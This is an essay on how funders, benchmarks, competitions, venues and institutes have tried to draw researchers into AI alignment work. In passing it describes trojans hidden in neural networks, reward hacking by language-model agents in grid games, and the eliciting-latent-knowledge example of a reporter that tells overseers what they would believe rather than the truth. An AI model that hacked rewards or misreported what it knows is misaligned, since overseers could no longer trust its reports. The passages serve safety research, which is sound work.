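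No one counted how many social scientists were interested in 2019, so we can't tell whether hundreds or hardly any would have applied if OpenAI had offered grants to universities. The 800 applications in 2025 show that many researchers wanted alignment funding on those terms, but not how many had never considered the subject before.

The clearest effect of the grants was probably that people could do the work without changing employers. In 2025 a psychologist could run these experiments without leaving a psychology department and go back to other research if the project failed, which makes the work much easier both to start and to stop.

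Economics gives a closer comparison because Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper, which offered no funding, and AISI's grants appealed to economists with nearly the same ideas. Bergemann, Koh and Morris published their paper seven months after the awards, and the grant may well have sped up that work. But Fudenberg and Liang's paper on delegation came out before AISI awarded any grants, so some economists were taking up alignment anyway.

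### What earlier grants led to

Ten years before the Alignment Project, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, ran what it called the first grant programme of its kind. Elon Musk had given FLI $10 million after a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. According to GiveWell's page *Future of Life Institute grant*, FLI planned to spend $6 million of this on the first competition. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. FLI announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that 37 teams would share about $7 million, an average of $189,000 each.

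Many of the projects were planned to run for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. Some grants were smaller. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reports receiving $49,310 for a year's work at AI Impacts, a small research project on the future of AI. This and another grant together paid for one part-time researcher.

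Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed the programme after 18 months. By then FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, just over one per project, and 87 workshops that recipients had organised or attended. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition and then joined Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising and probably would not have happened without the competition. Another eight grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and these people might well have done similar work anyway.

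These were a funder's rough judgements of its own grant, and Dewey had little confidence in them because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. They are still useful, partly because Open Philanthropy had a reason to judge the grant more favourably than it did. It became more worried about relabelling after seeing how a proposal could mention AI safety and then continue research the applicants would have done anyway. It also found that FLI had funded multi-year projects through a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for recipients to plan and hire.

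Some recipients of the 2015 grants stayed in the field. Stuart Russell of Berkeley founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, and Vincent Conitzer later ran the Carnegie Mellon laboratory that the Cooperative AI Foundation paid for. Both needed much larger backers for this. Russell had also argued publicly for work on alignment before receiving a grant, so the 2015 money doesn't fully explain his later work. Two successful careers are also weak evidence about what happened to the other 35 teams.

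FLI's programme may have had more influence through the people it connected. Dario Amodei sat on its review panel, and it supported a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt ran at a leading machine learning conference in 2016. He and Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that year. The paper offered no grants, but it came a year after FLI began paying people in the field to work on related problems. According to Open Philanthropy, an NSF programme director contacted Russell partly because of an open letter from FLI, and Russell argued for similar language in one of the NSF's own calls.

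The NSF later ran a $20 million programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, funded partly by Open Philanthropy. It made its first awards in 2023. University grants of this kind often last about three years, so the first recipients have barely had time to publish anything without that funding. Relabelling existing work is a particular risk here, because many engineers already studied the safety of learning systems in robots and vehicles and could apply without changing subject.

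OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme announced in December 2023, aimed more directly at newcomers. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and graduate students could apply for one-year fellowships worth $150,000. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team behind the programme. The company still supported outside researchers after that, contributing to the Alignment Project two years later. But students who had started on alignment with a fellowship could no longer count on advice or a job from the team that had chosen their projects.

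## Do benchmarks and competitions bring in researchers who stay?

A student who loses a fellowship may have to abandon a research project, but anyone with a computer can keep using a public benchmark. Benchmarks also help newcomers decide what to do first, which money alone doesn't. The Trojan Detection Challenge, which the Center for AI Safety ran in 2022, is a good example. The worry behind it was that someone might hide a trigger, or trojan, in a neural network and make it very hard to find. The organisers turned this worry into work that other people could do and publish:

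1. They fixed a task, which was to decide whether a given network contained a trojan.
2. They released 1,000 networks with the right answers, so that entrants could build detectors, and kept the answers for another 2,000 secret.
3. They chose a score that a program could calculate from an entrant's guesses.
4. They provided baseline scores from existing detectors.
5. They ranked the entries, and allowed only five submissions for the final set of networks so that nobody could find the answers by trial and error.
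6. They invited the winners to help write a paper.

The Trojan Detection Challenge offered a $50,000 prize pool and a talk at NeurIPS, according to its website. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) reports that entrants greatly improved on strong baselines. The organisers had already argued that trojans mattered, so entrants didn't have to. Nor did they have to persuade a reviewer that one detector was better than another.

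Researchers call this arrangement the common task framework. Competitors all attempt the same task using public training data, and a referee scores them on hidden data. It became popular because funders had stopped trusting AI researchers' own accounts of their progress. In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs judged that machine translation had produced impressive theories but few working systems, and his criticism nearly ended American funding for it. The field recovered in the 1980s, after researchers at IBM began to measure their progress on Canadian parliamentary records, which exist in both English and French. The US defence research agency DARPA then paid for contests with hidden test data.

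*Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the statistician David Donoho calls the combination of shared data, shared code and open competition "frictionless reproducibility". A newcomer can download the best existing program, change one part and see within hours whether its score improves, and even a small improvement may be enough for a paper.

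Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews, archives and computational analysis to study how benchmarking changed AI research. In most sciences, other researchers decide over several years whether a result matters, weighing its accuracy against its simplicity, cost and theoretical interest. In AI, benchmarks replaced much of this process with a single measure, predictive accuracy. They conclude that the change made scientists' roles clearer and let the field absorb talent quickly, but they also blame it for AI's concentration on ever-larger deep learning models. In a passage quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), they warn that when only record scores lead to prestigious papers, the safest choice is to make small improvements to proven methods.

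### Two early safety benchmarks

When Leike and colleagues released *AI Safety Gridworlds* in 2017, no comprehensive set of test environments for AI safety existed. They meant the games to lay the groundwork for one and to make discussion of the problems more concrete. The games covered four of the five problems from 2016, all except scalable oversight. Of those four, reward hacking became a major field while research on side effects shrank, which suggests that having a benchmark isn't enough to make a problem popular.

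The games were so small that a programmer could write an agent to pass them without learning anything useful about safety, so a high score in a competition was not very impressive. They also looked less relevant once researchers turned to language models, which at first couldn't play them well enough to be worth testing.

Researchers are now using the games again because language models can act as agents. Çağatan and Zhao point out that people usually discover reward hacking in leading models only after training, when outsiders can't retrain the model to study the cause. The grid games produce the behaviour on demand, and a university group can afford to train smaller models on them. In models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, Çağatan and Zhao found that the basic failure persisted both when they used larger models and when they prompted models to explore more.

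*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of the games to study whether an agent can discover safety rules from experience. In one game, the quickest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck. This route earns 45 points of visible reward but only 35 on the hidden score, while a short detour earns 43 on both. The study also includes five realistic versions of the same dilemmas, with tasks such as moving a database or reviewing documents for compliance.

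The benchmark has therefore outlasted the first wave of interest in it. This isn't evidence that its first users stayed, because a new group can find an old benchmark useful without help from its earlier users.

Safety Gym had a steadier history. OpenAI released it in 2019 to test whether agents could learn by trial and error without breaking safety limits. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its simulated robots, Point, Car and Doggo, which must reach a goal while avoiding unsafe areas. The environment records costs separately from reward, which suited researchers already working on constrained Markov decision processes, where costs have fixed limits. Peking University researchers released a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, in 2023.

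Safe exploration was already well studied, so Safety Gym probably served an existing community more than it created a new one. It made methods easier to compare, which may have helped researchers in that community recruit students.

### Estimating what a competition is worth

The most detailed attempt to measure the value of such events is *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), which presents estimates made for the Center for AI Safety, the contest's organiser. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is roughly a year's work on adversarial robustness by a research scientist of average ability. The benefit per participant is

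scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × chance of staying in AI × time discount) dt,

where the integral covers the 60 years after the event. The model counts a professor as ten scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of one during the doctorate. It treats research on trojans as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and research done a year later as worth 20 percent less. The benefit of an event is the difference between the total with it and the total without it.

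| Programme | Cost | Estimated benefit in QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS safety workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| A talented scientist working on trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| A talented doctoral student working on trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

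Competitions do well in this comparison mostly because they are cheap. The Trojan Detection Challenge cost about $300 per participant. The challenge did worse than the workshop partly because many of its entrants were engineers and, under the model's assumptions, engineers do not change their research afterwards.

The estimates depend on how many people changed what they worked on, which nobody had measured. The model assumes that half of the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered already worked on trojans, and that 2 percent of these researchers' work shifted towards trojans after the contest. That could mean everyone shifted slightly or one person in fifty changed subject. The figures came from asking practitioners what they believed, a method the post calls "not robust". It adds that the result could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views of which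 research is relevant.

The most surprising estimate is for the social event, which supposedly produced about half a research year per attendee, according to one reader who examined the code. The workshop estimates also suggest that large prizes add little. A version with $75,000 less in awards would have cost about two-thirds less and kept about 70 percent of the benefit.

The post suggests a better test: comparing participants' research before and after an event with that of similar people who did not take part. The Center for AI Safety doesn't seem to have published such a study. Researchers could now check which newcomers from 2022 were still publishing on safety three years later. The contest returned in 2023 with language models that contained thousands of trojans, according to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), but the organisers' decision to run it again isn't evidence that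 the entrants stayed in the field.

### Prizes without an answer key

Entrants to the 2022 Inverse Scaling Prize had to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. They submitted test questions instead of programs, so a linguist or psychologist could enter, and the organisers could plot the scores against model size. The organisers awarded eleven third prizes but no first or second prize. When Google researchers tested larger models on the eleven winning tasks, performance still fell steadily with size on only four. Others used the contest's data, but that doesn't show whether its winners continued to work on alignment.

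SafeBench, another Center for AI Safety competition, divided $250,000 in prizes among eight winning benchmarks in 2025. One was AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents resist prompt injections. Its developers had published it well before the competition closed, and they would have benefited from a good conference paper anyway. Prizes like this may direct attention to useful work without recruiting the people who do it.

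Theory is harder to reward because no program can score it. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. The standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Suppose a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may have predicted this, but people see only the video. They want to train a reporter, an added part of the system that truthfully answers questions using what the system knows.

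People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer. In those cases, a reporter that tells the truth gives the same answers as one that says whatever a human viewer would believe. Training therefore can't distinguish between them, and the second reporter would say that the diamond was safe.

Entrants proposed ways to favour the truthful reporter, and the judges looked for a situation in which each proposal would fail. The centre received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Including honourable mentions, it paid $274,000.

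This format let people contribute without computing power or even writing a program. But the judges had to read every proposal, and entrants couldn't find out on their own whether an idea worked. Someone who wanted to continue afterwards still needed an expert to look for flaws, whereas an entrant in the Trojan Detection Challenge could keep testing detectors alone. A contest like this may be a good way to find talented theorists, but they will probably need a job or a mentor to stay.

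### When a safety score measures general ability

Benchmarks can also attract people to the wrong work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. The researchers tested language models on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one capability score, giving more weight to the benchmarks that best separated the models. For chat models, this score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the rankings were identical, and a negative one that more capable models tended to be less safe.

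| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to attempts to get round restrictions | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
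| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, while the correlation among capability benchmarks averaged 67.5 percent. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, and they list attracting grants and improving a company's image among the motives. Their criticism covers ETHICS, whose development was led by Dan Hendrycks, a member of their team.

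A small change to a score can sometimes make it much less correlated with accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across language models. It is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. When Ren and colleagues used the calibration error alone, the correlation fell to 20.1 percent.

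A count of safety papers can overstate how many researchers benchmarks bring into lasting alignment work. Someone who joins the field to raise scores on TruthfulQA may publish for years while doing work that a model's developers would have done anyway, which adds little to alignment.

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, argued that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve. A reader replied that the correlations describe past models more than the benchmarks. Newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training, so both scores can rise together for different reasons. A researcher could even lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to test. adamk accepted that the correlations don't prove a causal link and might not hold for future models, but defended them as a practical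 place to start.

The criticism of QuALITY also seems too broad. In debate experiments, the judge can't read the text, and the result that matters is how much debate improves the judge's accuracy. Even if a model's own score on the questions tracks its capability, the gain from debate may not.

Later audits suggest that a benchmark can have a low correlation with capability and still be poor. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked models quite differently. These benchmarks may define the concept differently, so two groups that both report progress on refusing harmful requests may not share the single problem that a common task framework requires.

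A model with no judgement can also score well. R-Judge gives a model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each was unsafe. Its main score is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records the model catches and the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so it scores 0.690. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that this strategy beat five of 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. On a score that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, the strategy gets 0.5, no better than chance.

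Small samples can also produce misleading results. Among the first seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, those that were better at recognising harmless records seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was close to zero, at +0.02. Many benchmark papers would not have caught such an error. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 papers on language model benchmarks found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

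What a benchmark measures also limits what newcomers study. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only known risks and just 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. A researcher who starts from most of these benchmarks has little reason to look for new kinds of failure or ask which failures matter most.

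### Which disciplines can use a benchmark?

A benchmark needs a question whose answer someone already knows and an easy way to check each attempt. Machine learning problems often have both, and attacks on a model's security can too if the organisers write a clear rule for what counts as a success. Lotfi and colleagues argue that alignment as a whole doesn't have both, because people have to decide through deliberation what counts as aligned.

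Mathematicians can use a proof checker to confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it helps with alignment. Philosophers have no set of correct answers to test against for most of the questions on Dai's list. Legal scholars could build a test from settled cases, but not from the disputed ones where their judgement is most useful. Economists can turn their models into games with scores, but the Cooperative AI contests drew entrants from a field made up mostly of computer scientists.

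Most people make progress on a benchmark by trying many small changes. In machine learning, a program can run the benchmark thousands of times for little money. Social scientists could measure how accurately people judge AI debates, but they would have to pay new judges to test each new method, which makes it much harder for them to improve a result through many small changes.

Benchmarks may also drive some disciplines away. Lotfi and colleagues write that neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and physicists helped found NeurIPS but have since become marginal there. They blame a culture that rewards computing power and engineering. The rising cost of AI research would have had the same effect, so benchmarks may be only part of the cause.

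Social scientists have relevant skills for checking benchmarks. Desai and colleagues adapted a 1959 psychology method for testing whether two measures of the same trait agree. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, to examine whether models have a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. But computer scientists can borrow these methods, as they did with experiments on debate, so demand for them won't necessarily create jobs for psychologists.

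## How much depends on jobs, institutes and places to publish?

A psychologist can use ordinary methods to study how people judge AI debates and still damage their career by doing so. A doctoral student who wants to write a thesis on the subject needs a supervisor who can tell a good question about debate from a bad one. The student then needs to publish papers where hiring committees look, and to find an employer who wants more of the same work. If any of these is missing, the student will probably go back to a safer topic, however persuasive the appeal was.

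### Finding a supervisor

Until recently, few professors would have taken a student who wanted to work on alignment. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to convert them to a religion.

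Stuart Russell could ignore this because he was a senior professor at Berkeley and had co-written the standard textbook on AI. But he needed money to supervise more than a few students. In 2016 he had about $2.1 million from other sources, most of it already committed, and Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't announce a new centre without substantial extra funding. It made a grant that August, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened the same year. Open Philanthropy later renewed its support with almost $12 million over five years, partly to train students. By 2022, CHAI had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors and around 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers (CHAI 2022).

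Rohin Shah's career shows why such a group is useful. According to CHAI's *Our People*, Shah began a doctorate at Berkeley on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs), became convinced that alignment was important, and joined CHAI in his fourth year. At most universities he would have had to finish his original thesis or start again somewhere else.

CHAI could also supervise some social scientists, because its investigators include two psychology professors, Tania Lombrozo and Tom Griffiths. Griffiths supervised Vael Gates, who had very few suitable posts to apply for afterwards.

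Researchers who already have a doctorate in another field need a mentor more than a supervisor. PIBBSS, a nonprofit now called Principles of Intelligence, has run summer fellowships since 2022 that pair such people with alignment researchers. Its best-known success is Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who used a longer affiliate post to study how language models represent uncertainty, then co-founded the research organisation Simplex with the physicist Paul Riechers. Shai did change fields, but he had to help create an organisation to continue the work, and his case doesn't show how many fellows stayed. Working with a mentor for a few months can get someone started, but it doesn't lead to a job unless someone has created one.

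In computer science, supervisors are now scarcer than students. Applications to the MATS training programme rose about twentyfold in three years, and Saphra says that academia "is not hurting for students". Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand from students for advisors, and from funders for grant recipients, had pushed some language researchers into interpretability. Nobody has reported similar demand on psychology or law departments.

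### Publishing where hiring committees look

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference entirely of its own. To compare safety papers with papers on AI ethics, they could use the complete proceedings of two ethics conferences that both began in 2018, but for safety they had to extend an earlier collection with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A hiring committee judging a candidate's safety papers would have the same difficulty, because it couldn't check whether they had appeared at the field's main conference.

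Dedicated places to publish matter least to machine learning researchers, since the large conferences in their field accept safety papers. Researchers also organise safety workshops at NeurIPS, where students can get comments and meet possible collaborators. But *An Alignment Journal Features and Policies*, a plan for a new journal, notes that workshops don't provide the formal publications people need to advance their careers. AAAI, a long-established AI conference, has created a special track for alignment, where papers count as normal conference papers. That helps a computer scientist but would do much less for a psychologist whose department expects journal articles.

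Security researchers can also submit papers on attacks against models to the security conferences their departments already respect, or to SaTML, a newer conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. These venues make prompt injection a professionally safe topic, but they offer less to someone who wants to study the goals a misaligned model might have.

Philosophers probably have better places to publish alignment work than they did in 2019. Elliott Thornley's theorems on the shutdown problem appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, and *The Philosophical Quarterly* published an article by Adam Bales on AI takeover. Both authors worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Papers like these can support an application to a philosophy department, although many alignment researchers don't read these journals.

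The worst-served group may be theorists whose work is too mathematical for a machine learning conference and too close to AI for a mathematics journal. ILIAD, a conference for theoretical alignment research, tried new ways of paying reviewers and published its own proceedings. In early 2026, MacKinlay and Riedel's *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon* announced a journal that grew out of the same idea. They want to pay reviewers and credit them by name, have reviewers write a summary of each accepted paper, and eventually publish within about a month of submission. The journal will begin with theory, and its advisory board includes Irving and Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI.

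A new journal helps a career only after people outside it have learned to trust it, so the first people to publish in it take the biggest risk. That risk matters less to established theorists and to people in nonprofits, whose employers may not care where a paper appears. When one such journal was announced on the forum LessWrong, a reader said the announcement seemed to address the forum's users more than academics in general. The managing editors replied that this was how they tended to talk, and promised more conventional wording. They also hadn't decided how much philosophy to accept.

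Distill, which published Irving and Askell's call, shows the risk of depending on a new venue. It offered peer review for articles with interactive diagrams, which ordinary journals handled badly. Its volunteer editors burned out and paused it in July 2021. Anyone hoping to build a career on such articles lost the one journal that gave formal credit for them. Paying reviewers might help the new journal avoid part of this problem, but it doesn't keep editors from burning out.

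| Venue | Whose career it helps most | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS safety workshops | Machine learning students looking for comments and contacts | No formal publication |
| AAAI's alignment track | Computer scientists | Carries little weight in many other disciplines |
| Security conferences | Security researchers | Suit attacks and defences better than questions about a model's aims |
| Philosophy journals | Philosophers | Many alignment researchers don't read them |
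| ILIAD and the new journal | Theorists with no obvious place to publish | Few hiring committees know them |
| Online forums | People who want to work at nonprofits or AI companies | Uneven review and little academic credit |

None of these venues is an obvious choice for the psychologist with a thesis on debate. Studies of people are more common at the two ethics conferences, but the psychologist would meet colleagues there who are largely separate from safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller narrowed 102,329 conference papers down to 6,442 and found that over 80 percent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. They classed 45 percent of the 6,442 papers as purely about safety, 46 percent as purely about ethics and under 10 percent as about both. Safety researchers' collaborators were also safety specialists 73.5 percent of the time.

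The separation is less complete than these figures suggest. When Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both camps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report a sharper divide, with 95.4 percent of the 3,555 papers they studied not engaging with the other field. But a paper could fall into that group just by never mentioning the other field, and a technical paper on robustness may have no reason to mention it. Neither study shows that separate venues caused the separation, but both suggest that a newcomer who publishes on one side will meet few potential employers from the other.

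### Getting the next post

In November 2021 Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, made an appeal that people could answer without a supervisor or publications. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, Jones (2021) told readers who could write a substantial addition to a major machine learning library that the big safety laboratories wanted to interview them "today". Jones named Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research among the places to apply, and also sent the appeal, with Anthropic's job advertisement, to a mailing list for women in machine learning.

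The jobs existed because safety research had changed. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers could run experiments on a real language model. The experiments needed custom software of up to millions of lines, which few people in the field had learned to write. Jones expected many engineers to assume they would only tidy up other people's ideas, but said Anthropic drew no firm line between engineers and researchers. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers.

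Programmers who answered this appeal took little risk. They could leave an ordinary software company for Anthropic and go back if the work was disappointing. A psychologist who spends three years on debate may find it harder to return to psychology.

The appeal was for people who were already trained. Jones had meant to publish a companion post for engineers who weren't yet good enough, but found the subject much harder than expected. It is also unclear how many people the appeal recruited. Hiring figures for AI companies wouldn't show this, because they include product engineers who don't work on alignment.

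Taking a company job can make it harder for a researcher to return to a university. One former OpenAI employee told Transformer that lawyers, policy staff and communications staff reviewed papers before release, mostly for how they might look to outsiders. Some researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass this review. Someone who does excellent work under those conditions could still have little published work to show a hiring committee. Many will accept this because the average computer science doctoral student earns about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

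CHAI's former students have taken both routes. CHAI (2020) announced that Shah was going to DeepMind, Jaime Fernández Fisac to Princeton, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had written about incomplete contracts, to MIT. CHAI's list of alumni includes 15 former doctoral students, though some of their entries are out of date. Three became assistant professors, five joined DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, and five went to nonprofits that work on AI safety. One of the professors had begun a doctorate four years before CHAI opened, but even two or three professors can extend the work well beyond Russell's group by supervising students of their own.

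CHAI is also still active, and invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop in 2026. It has probably survived partly because its professors hold ordinary posts in computer science or psychology departments. Donors pay for much of the research (Russell 2023, *Progress Report*), but the professors would still have jobs if the donations stopped.

### Two closures at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had much less protection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 within Oxford's philosophy faculty to study large questions that ordinary departments neglected. It hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, before almost anyone had appealed for them. Its staff didn't have to teach and felt less pressure over time to publish in journals.

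The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) protected young researchers from the usual demands of an academic career only while they worked there. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006, reports in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that contracts lasted two or three years and that FHI offered an extension to perhaps 30 percent of the people it hired. Sandberg defends the system because it let FHI take chances on unusual candidates. But it meant that most young researchers would soon be looking for another job, possibly with fewer journal articles than their competitors.

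Money couldn't solve FHI's problems. In 2018 Open Philanthropy granted it £13.3 million, and the donation behind the grant was then the largest in the faculty's history. Much of it went unspent because the faculty first had little capacity to process appointments and later restricted them. FHI also found it nearly impossible to appoint a senior person whose discipline belonged to another faculty, a serious obstacle for an institute that wanted economists and computer scientists as well as philosophers. From 2020 the faculty froze both hiring and fundraising. FHI once had about 40 staff, but many of its researchers left, and it closed on 16 April 2024.

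Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* noted that the faculty never published its reasons for the freeze. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough interviewed former staff who thought the faculty and FHI valued different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said the faculty wanted papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world. Others thought FHI had been needlessly difficult to work with, and Sandberg admits it neglected university politics. Bostrom says Oxford told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and that the controversy over his 1996 email containing racist remarks, for which he had apologised in 2023, was not a reason for the closure.

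FHI's governance team had already left in 2021 to become an independent organisation. Jan Leike, who had spent time at FHI, helped develop RLHF, led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Stuart Armstrong, one of FHI's first two safety researchers, co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. The work therefore survived FHI's closure, which counts against the idea that research depends on any particular institute. But by then these people had other organisations to go to. If FHI had closed in 2012, its two safety researchers would have had very few.

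The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened at Oxford in 2018, seemed to have avoided FHI's mistakes. It brought together philosophers, economists and psychologists to ask how people could do the most good, and its staff published in well-regarded journals. Only a small part of this work concerned alignment. Ough described GPI as easier for academics to understand than FHI and pointed out that it had survived under the same faculty. GPI also closed, at the end of July 2025, and gave no reason in its closing statement.

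GPI's conventional habits helped its people more than they helped the institute. Someone who leaves with articles in respected journals can apply to departments where nobody has heard of the institute. GPI's programme for young economists placed 14 of them at universities including Chicago, MIT and the London School of Economics. David Thorstad, a critic of some common arguments about AI risk, had become a professor at Vanderbilt before GPI closed, and Thornley took a research post at MIT.

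Other organisations have tried to avoid FHI's difficulties with its host university. Timaeus and Resolution employ mathematicians without needing a university's permission. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports doctoral students who remain in ordinary departments. The foundation's approach is probably safer for the students, who would still have a degree programme, a supervisor and a recognised discipline if the foundation changed its plans.

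### Careers outside universities

Many people now enter AI safety without passing through any of these departments. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues describe a typical path in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. A computer science student joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows forum discussions, and decides to work on risks from AI. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads safety research on the same forums.

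Ahmed and colleagues argue that these overlapping groups form one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examine its forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, which together replace much of what a university provides. A newcomer can get help choosing a topic from career advisers, establish a reputation with a forum post, and show a prize to an employer. This support comes with the community's moral commitments, which Ahmed and colleagues think people need to understand before they can judge its claims about AI. Those claims increasingly influence companies and governments.

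People inside the community reply that journals would have refused much of its best early work. FHI's first years are evidence for this. When money was short, its staff felt they had to write papers other academics would recognise, sometimes on less important subjects, to pay the bills. Bostrom could turn to superintelligence partly because FHI protected him from those demands. Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated argument on a forum in 2020, whereas a journal would probably have asked for a systematic test first.

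Forums are also faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time when companies keep releasing new models. Nobody can know what journals would have done with papers never submitted to them. The reply is also weaker now that philosophy journals publish articles on AI takeover, but it still applies to results that are too preliminary or too urgent for a journal.

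Closed networks mostly disadvantage people who don't already belong to them. In 2023, Krueger reported that some safety researchers outside universities said they avoided machine learning venues because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the established conferences and rediscover old methods. Hiring can be just as closed. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing applicants for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to evaluate a stranger.

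A psychologist with a good thesis on debate would be a stranger to the alignment field. Even the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion happens, doesn't admit people as members just because they work on alignment professionally. They first have to earn existing members' trust, usually by posting good work on LessWrong. This takes time away from writing the journal articles that a psychology department would want, so someone who tries to enter both fields can end up with a weak application to each.

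## Does an appeal do better when a discipline can keep its own methods?

When an appeal calls for work that newcomers can do with their discipline's existing methods, they can write one paper for both fields instead of a separate paper for each. This should matter a lot, because changing subject is difficult even for established researchers.

Hill, Yin and colleagues studied the cost in *Nature* in 2025. To find out how far a paper departs from its author's earlier work, they compared the journals it cites with the journals that the author's previous papers cited. If r lists how often the new paper cites each journal, and e does the same for the earlier papers, the distance is

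1 − (r · e) / (|r| × |e|).

Hill and colleagues scored papers by how far they moved from a researcher's earlier work. A paper that cites the same journals as the earlier work, in the same proportions, scores 0, and one that cites none of them scores 1. A number theorist's first paper on language models would probably score close to 1. Across millions of papers and patents, impact fell steeply as researchers moved further from their earlier work. Hill and colleagues call this the "pivot penalty" and found it almost everywhere in science.

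Some of the penalty may have other causes. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of the research, mentions the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences. It also says the benefits of pivoting are under-explored. The second criticism matters for alignment because a mathematician's paper could get few citations and still help someone train a safer model.

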